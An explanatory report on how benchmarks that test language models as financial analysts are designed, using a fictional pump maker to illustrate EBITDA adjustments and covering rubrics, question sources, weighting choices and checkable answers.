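# How benchmarks of AI models as financial analysts are built

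## What financial analysts do and what a benchmark of their work contains

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models under the same conditions. Since 2021, researchers and companies have been building benchmarks from the work of financial analysts, who study companies and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. These benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest tasks, a model only has to report a company's revenue for a given year, while in the largest it has to value the company or write a research report of the kind investment banks produce.

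### From the filing to the research report

Each step of an analyst's work builds on the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the end. An example is Calder Pumps, a fictional American maker of industrial pumps with 50 million shares trading at $30 each.

The analyst first has to find the right source. Calder's shares trade on a US exchange, so the company must submit reports, called filings, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The annual Form 10-K contains the full financial statements and the notes that explain them, and the quarterly Form 10-Q is a shorter version. Form 8-K covers single events such as a merger or a bankruptcy, and companies must file most 8-Ks within four business days of the event, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*. Calder's annual results first appear in a press release attached to an 8-K. The release usually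 only summarises the statements that follow in the 10-K. Anyone can read these documents for free in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

The SEC (2026) proposed in May to let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of quarterly reports, and it had not adopted the proposal as of 24 November. If it does, benchmark authors will have fewer quarterly figures to ask about.

Next the analyst extracts the figures. Calder's 10-K for 2025 shows revenue of $800 million and net income (profit after all costs) of $60 million. Both figures follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. The analyst can make mistakes even when copying them, because a 10-K prints several years side by side and a company may later restate a figure.

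Analysts then adjust the reported earnings. To compare companies that borrow and pay tax differently, they often use EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are the yearly write-off of machines, patents and other long-lived assets. Calder earned $60 million after paying $20 million in interest and $20 million in tax and writing off $50 million, so its EBITDA is 60 + 20 + 20 + 50 = $150 million. The company itself also adds back $18 million of pay in shares and $12 million of restructuring costs, and reports "Adjusted EBITDA" of $180 million.

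That is a non-GAAP measure, a company's own figure that departs from the standard rules. According to the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), which gives the views of the regulator's staff, "earnings" in EBITDA means GAAP net income, and a company that calculates the measure differently must give it a different name. Calder must also show how it got from net income to its own number. The staff warn that leaving out normal, recurring cash operating expenses can mislead, and they count an expense as recurring even if it occurs irregularly. Calder has booked restructuring costs four years running, so the analyst treats the $12 million as an ordinary cost and settles on $168 million.

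Valuation starts from enterprise value, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash, or roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business. Calder has $400 million of debt and $100 million of cash, so its enterprise value is 1,500 + 400 − 100 = $1,800 million. Dividing that by EBITDA gives a multiple, which analysts compare with the multiples of similar companies. If Calder's competitors trade at 12 times EBITDA, the analyst multiplies Calder's EBITDA by 12, subtracts the $300 million of debt net of cash, and divides by the number of shares to get a value per share.

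| Measure of Calder's earnings | Amount | Current multiple | Value per share at 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $150m | 12.0 | $30.00 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, analyst's version | $168m | 10.7 | $34.32 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, Calder's version | $180m | 10.0 | $37.20 |

Whether the shares look cheap depends on which row is used. The 12 needs the same care because competitors may adjust their EBITDA differently. The SEC's staff caution that non-GAAP measures are not always comparable between companies.

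This arithmetic doesn't explain why Calder should trade at its competitors' multiple. The analyst also needs an investment thesis, a reasoned argument for buying, holding or selling. For example, the analyst might argue that investors treat Calder as a seller of new machines, whose orders collapse in a recession, but that a growing share of its revenue comes from spare parts, which customers need every year. A good thesis also addresses the case against it, which here is Calder's seemingly endless restructuring.

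Finally, the analyst writes a report. The CFA Institute's *Equity Research Report Essentials*, a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, puts the basic facts at the top of the report, including the ticker symbol (the short code under which the shares trade), the recommendation, the current price and the target price. The report then covers the company's finances, its industry and competitors, and a forecast of its financial statements. It ends with the valuation, the recommendation and the risks.

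An analyst's colleagues check a report before relying on it. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, a benchmark from the financial-AI company Rogo, that an answer is useful only if another analyst can trace the source, period, definition and assumptions behind it. A reviewer who sees only "$34" cannot tell whether the analyst chose the $168 million figure behind it on purpose or misread a table.

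### The parts of an item

An item is one benchmark question together with everything needed to mark it. Calder's restructuring puzzle has a close real counterpart in BigFinanceBench. It concerns Dayforce, a payroll software company, and its own adjusted figure for EBIT, which is EBITDA after depreciation and amortisation. Dayforce records part of its spending on writing software as an asset, and its adjusted EBIT excludes the later write-offs of that asset, so that part of the spending never reduces the figure. The question is whether last year's adjusted EBIT would be overstated if this spending were treated as a real cost, and by how much.

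The item's author also lists the documents that an answer should draw on. A second expert uses the list to check the work, but the model has to find the documents itself. An expert writes the reference answer in advance. In this case, it is that the figure was overstated by $90.1 million and falls from $410.5 million to $320.4 million. The answer key consists of the reference answer and a rubric, a checklist of criteria that here has 30 lines worth 91 points. Finding the $410.5 million earns four points, and recognising that "last year" means the year to 31 December 2024 earns two. The phrase "last year" fits poorly with the benchmark's own rule that questions must be time-anchored, meaning tied to a stated date so that the answer does not change later.

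Benchmark makers differ over who writes the key. Rogo had 52 finance professionals write both halves by hand, and a separate panel of 12 reviewed them, redoing each calculation independently. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, from the testing company Vals AI, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) had experts write the answer and the steps towards it. A language model then broke each answer into separate checks, which the paper's authors reviewed. One expert's two-sentence answer about the used-car dealer Carvana became five checks, three on figures and two on the reasons for the change. Each additional question takes more expert time. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a way to save some of that time by having experts write general guidance once and software draft a rubric for each new query.

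Some items have no single reference answer. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Samaya AI, grades answers to open-ended research requests against rubrics that average 52.5 criteria, each labelled with the kind of public source that supports it. An unrelated 2026 benchmark of 25 long financial-modelling tasks has the same name, so this report calls the two FrontierFinance (Samaya) and FrontierFinance (modelling).

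Most recent finance benchmarks test agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop until they submit an answer. The software that supplies the tools, instructions and limits is called the harness. Rogo's harness gives each model up to 50 steps and tools to search the web, search SEC filings, read pages and run Python code. Vals AI's harness also has two search tools, plus separate tools for saving web pages and reading them back. It gives the model the current date too, because models otherwise tend to guess it, sometimes wrongly. These details matter when comparing results, because Zhang and colleagues found that the harness, as well as the model, strongly affects the quality of the answers.

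Another language model, called the AI judge, then grades the result against the answer key. The judge may receive only the final answer or, as at Rogo, the whole visible record of searches and calculations.

The last decision is which questions to publish. Once a question and its answer are online, they can end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it makes the benchmark test memory instead of analysis. Benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set of questions private. Bigeard and colleagues published 50 of their 537 questions, offered 150 to researchers on request and kept 337 private. Rogo released 50 of 928, chosen so that they rank models almost exactly as the full set does. Samaya published 220 and reserved about 4,300. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the private questions for mistakes.

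### Three aims that pull against each other

A benchmark maker wants items to be checkable, so that competent markers reach the same verdict. The items should also represent what firms pay analysts to do. They should be hard enough that the best models fail many of them, because otherwise the benchmark saturates, meaning it no longer separates those models. Calder shows why it is hard to meet all three requirements at once.

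The $800 million revenue figure takes a minute to check, and finding it doesn't require a senior analyst. The $168 million is closer to real work, but a marker can check it only if the question specifies how to treat restructuring, which is the decision an analyst would otherwise have to make. The $34 depends on which competitors the analyst chose. Two experienced analysts could disagree for years over the thesis about spare parts, and a rise in the share price might have some other cause. In this example, the parts closest to senior work are the hardest to check.

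To keep answers checkable, Wang and colleagues accept a question only if any finance expert using a legitimate method would reach the same final figure. This rule excludes opinions, and therefore the thesis. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from JPMorganChase, judges whole research reports in two ways. It compares forecasts and target prices with what later happened, and it assesses the quality of the argument. The second judgment is largely subjective, and making it by hand took each expert tens of hours per report.

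A rubric makes a large open question easier to grade by splitting it into many small closed ones, but these tend to be about facts. FrontierFinance (Samaya) was designed to cover an investor's whole workflow, yet 74% of its criteria check extracted facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the need for objective criteria. A report on Calder could earn most of its points for correct figures even if its argument were poor.

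A similar conflict arises because analysts constantly ask about the latest quarter or the current price, and the right answers keep changing. A benchmark maker can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers never change, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it sharply limits the variety of questions. Instead, they date each query and grade the answer by what was known on that day. They also leave out predictions, although forecasting is a large part of analysts' work.

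Selecting questions for difficulty makes a benchmark less representative of the job. Junior finance staff can spend up to 40% of their week gathering data, according to a PwC report that Bigeard and colleagues cite, so a representative sample of their work would include many lookups that current models handle well. Rogo instead included only questions that its own agent and at least one other leading system had got wrong. This keeps the test hard, but the mix of questions depends partly on where those systems were weak. Wang and colleagues say that it is not a "frequency-weighted census of analyst workloads".

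These benchmarks have largely moved away from tasks whose answers are easy to check. In 2021, FinQA and TAT-QA tested arithmetic on a page or table supplied with the question. FinanceBench followed in 2023 with questions about companies' filings. By 2025, the Finance Agent Benchmark required agents to search for the documents, and the answers included summaries and explanations as well as numbers. Tasks that take many hours appeared in 2026, such as building the financial models in FrontierFinance (modelling), where the grader must mark a whole piece of work.

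## Choosing questions that represent analysts' work

Before writing questions, benchmark makers have to decide which parts of an analyst's job to test and how many questions to give each part. Most ask analysts for a list of typical tasks or for the questions themselves. Others collect questions that users have typed into a financial service, or take them from professional exams. Very few have measured how often analysts do each task, although a representative test would need that.

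### Asking practitioners for a list of tasks

For the Finance Agent Benchmark, Bigeard and colleagues consulted seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. The experts identified the analyses that people in their jobs commonly do using public documents, and the team sorted these into nine categories. The experts then wrote 537 questions across these categories.

| Category (2025) | Difficulty | Questions | Example |
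|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | Easy | 102 | Salesforce's revenue in a given quarter |
| Qualitative retrieval | Easy | 97 | Microsoft's products and business model |
| Numerical reasoning | Easy | 83 | Share of Amazon's revenue from its cloud business, and its growth |
| Complex retrieval | Medium | 29 | Summary of Viking Therapeutics' latest capital raise |
| Adjustments | Medium | 43 | Lemonade's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 |
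| Beat or miss | Medium | 69 | Lam Research's revenue against its own forecasts |
| Trends | Hard | 33 | Region where Airbnb's revenue grew most |
| Financial modelling | Hard | 47 | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions |
| Market analysis | Hard | 34 | Revenue growth compared across five technology companies |

The experts could tell from experience which tasks are common, but seven people's recollections don't establish how common each one is. They also told the team that a significant part of their job is working with spreadsheets and other structured tables, but the benchmark has only a few questions of that kind.

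### Counting by question or by category

Bigeard and colleagues report two overall scores. The first is the share of the 537 questions that a model got right, so categories with more questions affect it more. For the second, they calculate that share for each of the nine categories and average the results, so every category counts equally.

The two ways of weighting the questions put different models first. OpenAI's o3 led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) by 46.8% to 45.9% when each category counted equally, but Claude led by 52.0% to 51.4% when each question counted equally.

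The 282 easy questions in the table make up 53% of the score when questions count equally, but only a third when categories do. Weighting categories equally also makes each of the 29 complex retrieval questions count 3.5 times as much as each of the 102 quantitative retrieval questions. Since the change in weighting reverses the order of o3 and Claude, o3 must have done better relative to Claude in the smaller categories, on balance, than in the larger ones.

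These gaps are too small to show which model was better, since each score has a margin of about 2.2 points either way. The choice of weights still needs a justification. Bigeard and colleagues prefer to weight categories equally because the retrieval categories are overrepresented and often require far fewer tool calls. Equal weights make sense for measuring how well a model handles many kinds of task.

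A benchmark's average score may not show how much of an analyst's work a model could do. For that, each category's weight should match the time analysts spend on it. Weighting categories equally assumes that analysts spend as long on capital raises as on looking up figures. Weighting by question is also a guess, because the experts' 102 questions on quantitative retrieval make up 19% of the benchmark, but analysts may not spend 19% of their time on it. A firm that wants help with one kind of task should probably ignore both averages and look at the score for that category.

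### From lookups to workflows

*Finance Agent v2* (2026), Vals AI's successor to the benchmark, has 927 questions. It keeps the categories for adjustments, financial modelling and market analysis and replaces the other six, including those for lookup. Vals AI wanted the categories to follow analysts' workflows instead of levels of retrieval, and wanted a harder test because models could by then handle simple retrieval. Models still have to find figures, but a question now usually requires them to combine information from several filings.

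| Category (version 2) | Example | Best score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Rapid7's quarterly results against its earlier forecasts | Above 70% |
| General quantitative | Inventory efficiency at Home Depot and Lowe's | Above 70% |
| General qualitative | How Walmart, Costco and Target each use their capital | Above 70% |
| Disclosure analysis | Changes in Boeing's segment reporting over three years | Mid-60s |
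| Market analysis | Reaction of Sun Communities' shares to the sale of a business | Mid-60s |
| Adjustments | Honeywell's operating income reconciled to its segment profit | 45–50% |
| Comparables | Large US banks ranked by their spare capital | 45–50% |
| Financial modelling | Whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri | Low 20s |
| Precedents | Multiples paid in recent takeovers of industrial distributors | Low 20s |

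Comparables are similar companies and their multiples, such as the competitors whose multiples gave the 12 times EBITDA used for Calder. Precedents are the multiples that buyers paid in past takeovers. Analyzing both is standard work for analysts, but the 2025 categories didn't include it.

The new categories have made the mix of questions more important. In June, the best models would have scored more than 70% on a test drawn only from the top three rows and less than 25% on one drawn only from the bottom two.

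The new list also mixes two jobs. Vals AI describes the categories as equity-research workflows but aims the questions at the depth expected of a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. Calder's analyst works in equity research. Collecting the multiples from past takeovers is much more the daily work of investment bankers, who help companies raise money and buy one another.

*Investor's Last Exam* (October 2026), a set of equity investment tasks, groups them by what the analyst must deliver and the judgement this requires. For example, its 13 forecasting and modelling tasks require products such as earnings forecasts, and the analyst must separate observed signals from assumptions. Another 11 require a complete research report. Because real assignments don't divide neatly into these categories, a task that draws on several skills goes into the one that matches its main objective.

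### Having practitioners write the questions

For BigFinanceBench, Rogo relied on the experience of 52 contributors, who wrote questions like those they face at work. Wang and colleagues labelled the questions by workflow only afterwards. Most of the contributors are current or former investment bankers and private equity investors, and fewer come from equity research and related investing jobs. Most of the contributors live in the US.

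The questions reflect their writers' backgrounds. One question is how much Spotify's executives would receive in total if a buyer offered $800 a share. Finding the reference answer, $23.7 billion, requires going through shareholdings, options and severance terms. A banker working on a takeover would need that figure, but an equity analyst might not calculate one for years.

The nine workflows are broader than the Finance Agent's 2025 categories. Earnings quality, mergers and acquisitions, valuation, and operating measures (such as subscriber retention) have the most questions. The other five are capital structure, forecasting, private capital, executive pay and governance, and trading in capital markets. Technology, media and telecoms companies appear most often.

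Even these labels are approximate. Wang and colleagues had a language model assign each question to a workflow three times, changing the order of the options each time. The model chose the same workflow all three times for 78% of the questions and a different one each time for 5.4%.

Steps that retrieve a figure make up 48% of the rubric criteria but only 29.5% of the points, because authors gave more points to calculations. A model that is good at finding figures therefore gains less from that skill than it would if all criteria were worth the same.

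The mix of workflows probably affects which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished within 0.3 points of one another on rubric score, but they were strong in different workflows. None of the three had the best result on more than 37.7% of the questions. Changing the number of questions about takeovers could reorder them. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their mix matches analysts' real workloads.

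### Collecting questions from users

Using questions that people have actually asked avoids the problem of experts misremembering their own jobs. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 28,860 questions from financial platforms that serve investors in Chinese and US shares. Software first grouped the users' queries by type and removed personal data. Ten front-line employees, each with more than five years' experience, then discarded invalid and duplicate questions, and six senior experts cross-checked the rest. The reviewers kept some typos and irrelevant details because real users' questions often contain them.

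The collection covers situations that are rare in question sets written by experts. In 3,963 of the questions, a user asks why a share price suddenly rose or fell. Another 4,497 are conversations in which the answer depends on what the user asked earlier.

But many of the users aren't analysts. They include novices, short-term investors and wealthy individuals, as well as banks and securities firms. A novice may really want to know why a share fell this morning, but that is a customer's question. Conversations of working analysts would represent their work more closely, and some investment research benchmarks use them.

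The category sizes also don't show how often users ask each kind of question. Three categories have exactly 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, which looks like the result of quotas. Another 4,049 questions ask for a share's closing price, and their number depended on when Guo and colleagues stopped collecting them (24 December 2025). They keep the detailed review standards secret for business privacy, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of query the reviewers removed.

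### Borrowing professional exams

The best-known exams for investment analysts lead to the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification and have three levels. In the mock exams collected for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), Level I has 180 multiple-choice questions, Level II has 88 and Level III has 44. Most questions at the two higher levels come with a case of several paragraphs and some tables.

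There is a good case that exams represent analysts' work, because the CFA Institute continuously surveys practitioners about what they do and updates the curriculum accordingly (Kanokogi, 2026, *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*). Multiple-choice answers are also easy to mark. The written part of Level III is harder to mark, and *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) reports that models' essay scores varied quite a bit, though many models passed.

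The drawback is that most of the problem in an exam question is already solved. A question about Calder Pumps would give its earnings, list the costs that management adds back and ask which of three EBITDA figures is right. At work, the analyst has to find the filing, notice that the restructuring costs recur every year and decide what to do about them. Kanokogi, who passed all three levels, says that "the critical part is what we have not written down" and that judgement came later, from the market, painful mistakes and working with great investors.

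The CFA exams are no longer much of a test for leading models. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave recent models 980 questions from eight mock exams, and most of the models passed all three levels. GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written answers of Level III.

Exam questions can still distinguish between weaker models. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,993 questions, about two thirds of them multiple-choice, in eight sets. It compared four Qwen3 models of different sizes. All four scored between 85% and 87% on FinQA, TAT-QA and a related older test, but on the exam-style sets the smallest scored 69% and the largest 84%.

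Questions modelled on higher levels of the CFA exam are also generally harder for AI models. All 12 models that Stanishevskii and colleagues compared scored lower on Level III questions than on Level I questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80% at Level I to 58% at Level III, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly at Level II before falling to 82% at Level III.

FINESSE-Bench is less like an analyst's job than its CFA-style question sets suggest. Half of its questions are about either derivatives, such as options, or technical analysis, which is predicting prices from patterns in past trading. The analyst who values Calder from its filings may never use either. The questions come from public websites and teaching materials, and Stanishevskii and colleagues didn't fully record where each one came from. They acknowledge that some may be in models' training data.

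### Measuring how often analysts do each task

Official statistics on occupations are one possible source of weights. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BizCompass*, used O\*NET, the US database of occupations and their tasks, and discussions with more than ten financial institutions. They found that analysis, trading and consulting together span over 80% of business scenarios. This supports their choice of three roles to test, but it doesn't show how an analyst divides the working day.

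A survey can show which tasks a benchmark should cover. For *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from the company Mercor, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professionals, including 58 financial and investment analysts, how they spend their time. The analysts reported spending 47.2% of their working time on core activities and most of the rest on meetings, messages, administration and learning. Financial modelling took up 23.5% of the core time, or about 11% of all working time, and research took up 13.6% of the core time.

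The benchmark's tasks don't follow these proportions. Of its 160 investment-banking tasks, 42 involve discounted cash flow models, which value a company by forecasting its future cash and converting it to today's value. Another 46 test how changing the assumptions affects a result. Only three are market or sector research, though other tasks may also include some research. Vidgen and colleagues used the survey to inform their choice of tasks, not to set quotas.

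Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) used a survey to set quotas for *BankerToolBench*. They asked 193 current and former investment bankers how often a junior banker does each task, from "Never" to "Almost every day", and how long it takes, from under 15 minutes to over a year. Respondents rated only the tasks they had direct experience of, and could name tasks missing from the list. A second survey, of 129 bankers, helped identify the most valuable kinds of work.

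For each of the valuable tasks, Lau and colleagues averaged the ratings for frequency and for duration, rescaled the two averages to make them comparable, and added them. Each task's share of the total across these tasks became its target share of the benchmark. Of the 100 finished tasks, 37 are financial modelling, 30 are valuation and 27 are materials for clients. The quotas also simplify weighting, because the number of tasks in each category already reflects its weight and every task can count equally.

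These shares still aren't shares of working time, because Lau and colleagues add frequency and duration instead of multiplying them. Suppose a banker does one task for two hours every working day, or about 500 hours a year, and another for five hours once a year. If the first rates 1.0 for frequency and 0.3 for duration, its weight is 1.3. If the second rates 0.1 and 0.4, its weight is 0.5. The first task takes 100 times as many hours as the second but gets less than three times the weight.

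The answers also depend on who took the survey. About 58% of the respondents worked on mergers and acquisitions, and 62% of the tasks belong to that field. Almost three quarters of the respondents had left banking. Most importantly, the respondents came from banking, so the most careful measurement of analysts' work covers a related profession rather than equity analysts like the one who writes about Calder.

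One way to choose questions about equity research is to count what appears in finished reports. *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* (2024) classifies the statements in analysts' reports by the questions they answer. About 48% of the statements could be extracted from public text, and only 3.6% counted as analysis, meaning the weighing and summarising of facts that leads to a recommendation. A benchmark with the same proportions would consist mostly of figures. But the number of statements is a poor measure of effort, since a three-sentence thesis may have taken a week.

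*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) may offer a better basis, since it estimates how much time workers spend on each task in O\*NET. In one forestry job, AI could speed up tasks such as keeping tallies of trees, but each of these takes much less time than cutting trees or operating heavy machinery. Benchmark makers could use similar estimates for financial analysts, so that a model's success at tasks that take little time would count for less.

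### What stays out

Some parts of an analyst's job are missing from benchmarks because they are hard to publish or simulate. Analysts often use paid databases and their firm's own files. BigFinanceBench allows only public sources, and Bigeard and colleagues note that access to internal contracts and private databases could significantly change results in real use. BankerToolBench and APEX-Agents imitate private files. BankerToolBench supplies each task with documents like those in a bank's data room, made from public information. For APEX-Agents, teams of professionals spent days working on projects, most of them for invented companies, and the agent searches the emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced.

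Clients are mostly absent too, so the model can't ask them questions. If Calder's analyst doesn't know whether a portfolio manager wants restructuring treated as a cost, she can ask and find out in seconds. In BigFinanceBench, the agent can't ask for clarification, so the question has to state any assumption that isn't obvious. The instructions in APEX-Agents expressly forbid asking for clarification. Lau and colleagues leave some choices of method open, as a senior banker would, and the agent has to make a sensible decision alone. None of these setups tests whether a model knows when to ask for clarification.

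The benchmarks built on company filings also lean heavily towards the US, probably in part because US filings are freely available on EDGAR. BigFinanceBench consists mostly of English-language questions about US-listed companies, and the market data in BankerToolBench covers about 690 US companies. Analysts elsewhere read filings in other formats and languages, often prepared under other accounting rules.

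Tests in other languages mostly have questions that are less like an analyst's work. *CFinBench* (2024) has 99,100 questions in Chinese, all single-choice, multiple-choice or true-or-false, and professional qualifications are one of its four main categories. The Russian part of FINESSE-Bench has 324 competition problems in subjects such as economics and game theory. BizFinBench.v2 comes closer to an analyst's work, with 2,000 questions in which a model ranks Chinese companies using their periodic reports. Wang and colleagues caution against extending their results to non-US or non-English work. A fund that invests in Brazilian or Polish companies would have to write its own questions.

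## Writing questions whose answers can be checked

A portfolio manager worried about a company's borrowing will probably ask the analyst, "Is this company's debt high?" The analyst knows which company the manager means, what prompted the worry and what counts as high in that industry. A model taking a benchmark has none of this background, so the question writer has to rewrite the question until it has one right answer.

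In BigFinanceBench, Wang and colleagues require each question to be tied to a specific date or period and to state its assumptions. Its answer must be a figure that any expert would reach and that a marker can grade as right or wrong. The answers are mostly amounts of money, multiples or percentages, and the question specifies the units and the rounding.

### From a vague question to a number

The table applies these rules one at a time to Calder Pumps, which had $400 million of debt and $100 million of cash at the end of 2025.

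| Version | Question | Answers a competent analyst could give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is Calder's debt high? | Yes, no, or "compared with what?" |
| 2 | Was Calder's debt high on 31 December 2025? | The same, but later events don't change them |
| 3 | What was the ratio of Calder's debt on that date to its 2025 EBITDA? | 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 or 2.7 |
| 4 | The same, but subtract cash from debt and add back pay in shares, but not restructuring costs, to EBITDA | 1.786, 1.79, 1.8 or 2 |
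| 5 | The same, as a multiple rounded to one decimal place | 1.8 |

If the question has no date, its reference answer could be outdated as soon as Calder files its next report. Rogo gives "2Q25" as an example of a good date and "last quarter" as a bad one. Even "2Q25" can be ambiguous, because a company whose financial year ends in June finishes its second quarter in December. A full date is safer. Version 2 is only about the past, but the manager wants to know about Calder's debt now, and whether it can repay what falls due next year.

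Version 3 loses the most because it drops the word "high". According to Rogo, borrowing that looks reckless in one business can be entirely rational in another. If Calder does earn steady money from spare parts, it can carry more debt than a company whose orders collapse in every recession. The manager's question therefore depends on the same argument as the investment thesis, and version 3 removes that argument. It also removes the choice of measure. An analyst might instead have compared Calder's EBITDA with its interest bill and found that it covers the interest 7.5 times.

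An author could define "high" with a threshold, for example by asking whether the ratio was above 2.5, but a model could guess the answer half the time, and the threshold would be the author's opinion.

Version 3 still has six defensible answers because the analyst can choose whether to subtract Calder's cash and which of three versions of EBITDA to use. Version 4 specifies both choices, so the analyst no longer has to decide how to treat restructuring costs.

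Specifying the rounding takes little effort, but the question writer has to choose it carefully. Rounded to a whole number, the ratio is 2 with any of the three versions of EBITDA, so a model that used Calder's flattering figure would get full marks. Too much precision can make a sound answer look wrong because of a small rounding difference early in the calculation. BigFinanceBench rounds only the final figure. Where an intermediate value has endless decimals, the paper sets a margin of error and checks that every value within that margin still leads to the right answer.

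### How many experts have to agree

BigFinanceBench gives points for the steps as well as the final figure, but experts who agree on the figure may reach it by different steps. To calculate revenue for the last twelve months, for example, one analyst might add up the last four quarters, while another takes the last annual figure, adds the quarters reported since then and subtracts the same quarters of the year before. A rubric that gave points for finding the annual figure would penalise the first analyst, whose method is also correct.

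As a rule of thumb, Wang and colleagues told rubric authors to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in any perfect answer, whichever legitimate method the answer uses. They never tested whether the rubrics meet this threshold, and describe it as something for authors and reviewers "to think with".

Each question's author and reviewer exchanged comments until both were satisfied, and 81% of the questions have substantive comments or edits on record. But agreement between two people is weak evidence that 100 experts would agree. If only 70 of 100 experts would accept a step, two experts picked at random would both accept it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The busiest reviewer also checked more than a quarter of the questions, so one person's judgment of what any expert would accept affected a large part of the benchmark.

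Even a rubric that met the standard would leave room for disagreement, because the 95% applies to each line separately. The average rubric has 17 lines. If experts' doubts about different lines were unrelated, an expert would accept all 17 only 42% of the time (0.95^17). The real figure is probably higher, because an expert who accepts one line is more likely to accept the others.

A better way to test a question would be to have several experts answer it without seeing the reference answer, and to rewrite it if their answers differ. That would multiply the cost of expert work, which is the most expensive part of making a benchmark.

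### A finished example

BigFinanceBench's question about a takeover of Spotify shows how much detail the rules require. It gives the offer price, $800 a share, and lists what to count as a payout to the executives. It adds the date 30 September 2025 to the phrase "latest disclosed", which would be too vague on its own. The answer must be rounded to the nearest tenth of a billion dollars.

The list matters most because, without it, an analyst might reasonably count only the payments that a takeover triggers and leave out shares that the executives already own. At the offer price, the 21.9 million shares held by Daniel Ek, the chief executive at the time, account for $17.5 billion of the $23.7 billion reference answer.

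The rubric, which has 15 lines worth 31 points, still leaves some room for argument. One line gives three points for valuing options with the "treasury stock method", which assumes that the company spends the money it receives from option holders on buying back shares. Suppose an executive has 100 options to buy shares at $300, and the shares trade at $800. Exercising the options brings the company $30,000, which buys back 37.5 shares, and the remaining 62.5 shares are worth $50,000. An analyst could instead multiply the $500 gain per share by 100 and get the same $50,000. If the marker takes the line literally, this analyst loses three points despite using a legitimate method.

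An answer gets another point if it says that Ek receives no severance because he is due to leave the job at the end of 2025. But he still held the job on the date in the question, so an expert could reasonably include the severance.

The rubric's last line also accepts any total within 1% of $23.7 billion. That margin, $237 million either way, is more than twice the $100 million precision the question requires. An answer that left out another executive, Alex Norström, would be only $148.8 million too low and would still fall within the margin. A marker could catch this mistake using the rubric's separate lines for Norström, but not from the final figure alone.

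### Splitting a large task into small ones

Some tasks are too broad to turn into one question with one answer, but benchmark builders can keep such a task and grade the parts that have fixed answers. *Towards Competent AI for Fundamental Analysis in Finance* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this for financial statement analysis. Its benchmark, FinAR-Bench, uses the accounts of 100 companies listed in Shanghai and splits the work into three subtasks.

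In the first subtask, the model copies up to 32 items, such as revenue and inventories, from the accounts into a table. In the second, it calculates indicators such as return on equity, which is profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company. In the third, it decides which conditions in a list are true, for example that return on equity increased, and then writes an interpretation of the true ones.

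The Shanghai exchange publishes accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that software can read it. The correct tables follow from those labels, so nobody had to write the answer key by hand. Other researchers could repeat the method wherever companies file in the same format.

Wu and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them released in 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the percentage of required entries that five of the six largest models got right. For the indicators, it gives separate results for exact answers and for answers within 1% of the correct value.

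| Model | Extraction | Indicators, exact | Indicators, within 1% | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 35% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 34% | 64% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 38% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99% | 21% | 58% | 64% |

Large models could already copy figures almost perfectly when given the right pages. Their results on the indicators look much worse, but depend heavily on how much error the scoring allows. DeepSeek-R1 leads if only exact answers count, and o1 leads if an error of 1% is acceptable. Neither tolerance is obviously right, since an analyst comparing two companies would rarely care about a 1% difference in return on equity but would care about one in reported revenue.

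Some of what looked like poor calculation came from an assumption that the question left out. The basic version of the second subtask names the indicators without giving formulas, and the answer key uses a 360-day year to calculate how long a company holds its inventory. An analyst who used 365 days would get a result 1.4% higher and fail even the looser test. When Wu and colleagues added the formulas to the instructions, most of the medium and large models improved substantially.

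The scores for the conditions also overstate the models' ability. The conditions come in opposite pairs, such as "return on equity increases" and "return on equity decreases", so guessing gets about half of them right. Three of the smallest models scored between 50% and 52%. A model can also get the direction of a change right after miscalculating its size.

The written interpretation has no fixed answer, so Wu and colleagues had three AI judges compare the five models' interpretations in pairs. On average, o1 won 634 of its 720 comparisons and DeepSeek-R1 won 625, far more than the other three. But a human finance expert who read these two models' interpretations of one company credited o1 with basic financial understanding and found that DeepSeek-R1's analysis, which described a rise in a profit margin from 7.98% to 10.98% as a significant deterioration, had "no practical use value".

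One company is too few to rank the models, but the example shows that a model can do well on the checkable subtasks and then draw a conclusion that contradicts its own figures. Splitting the task into subtasks doesn't make that conclusion any easier to check.

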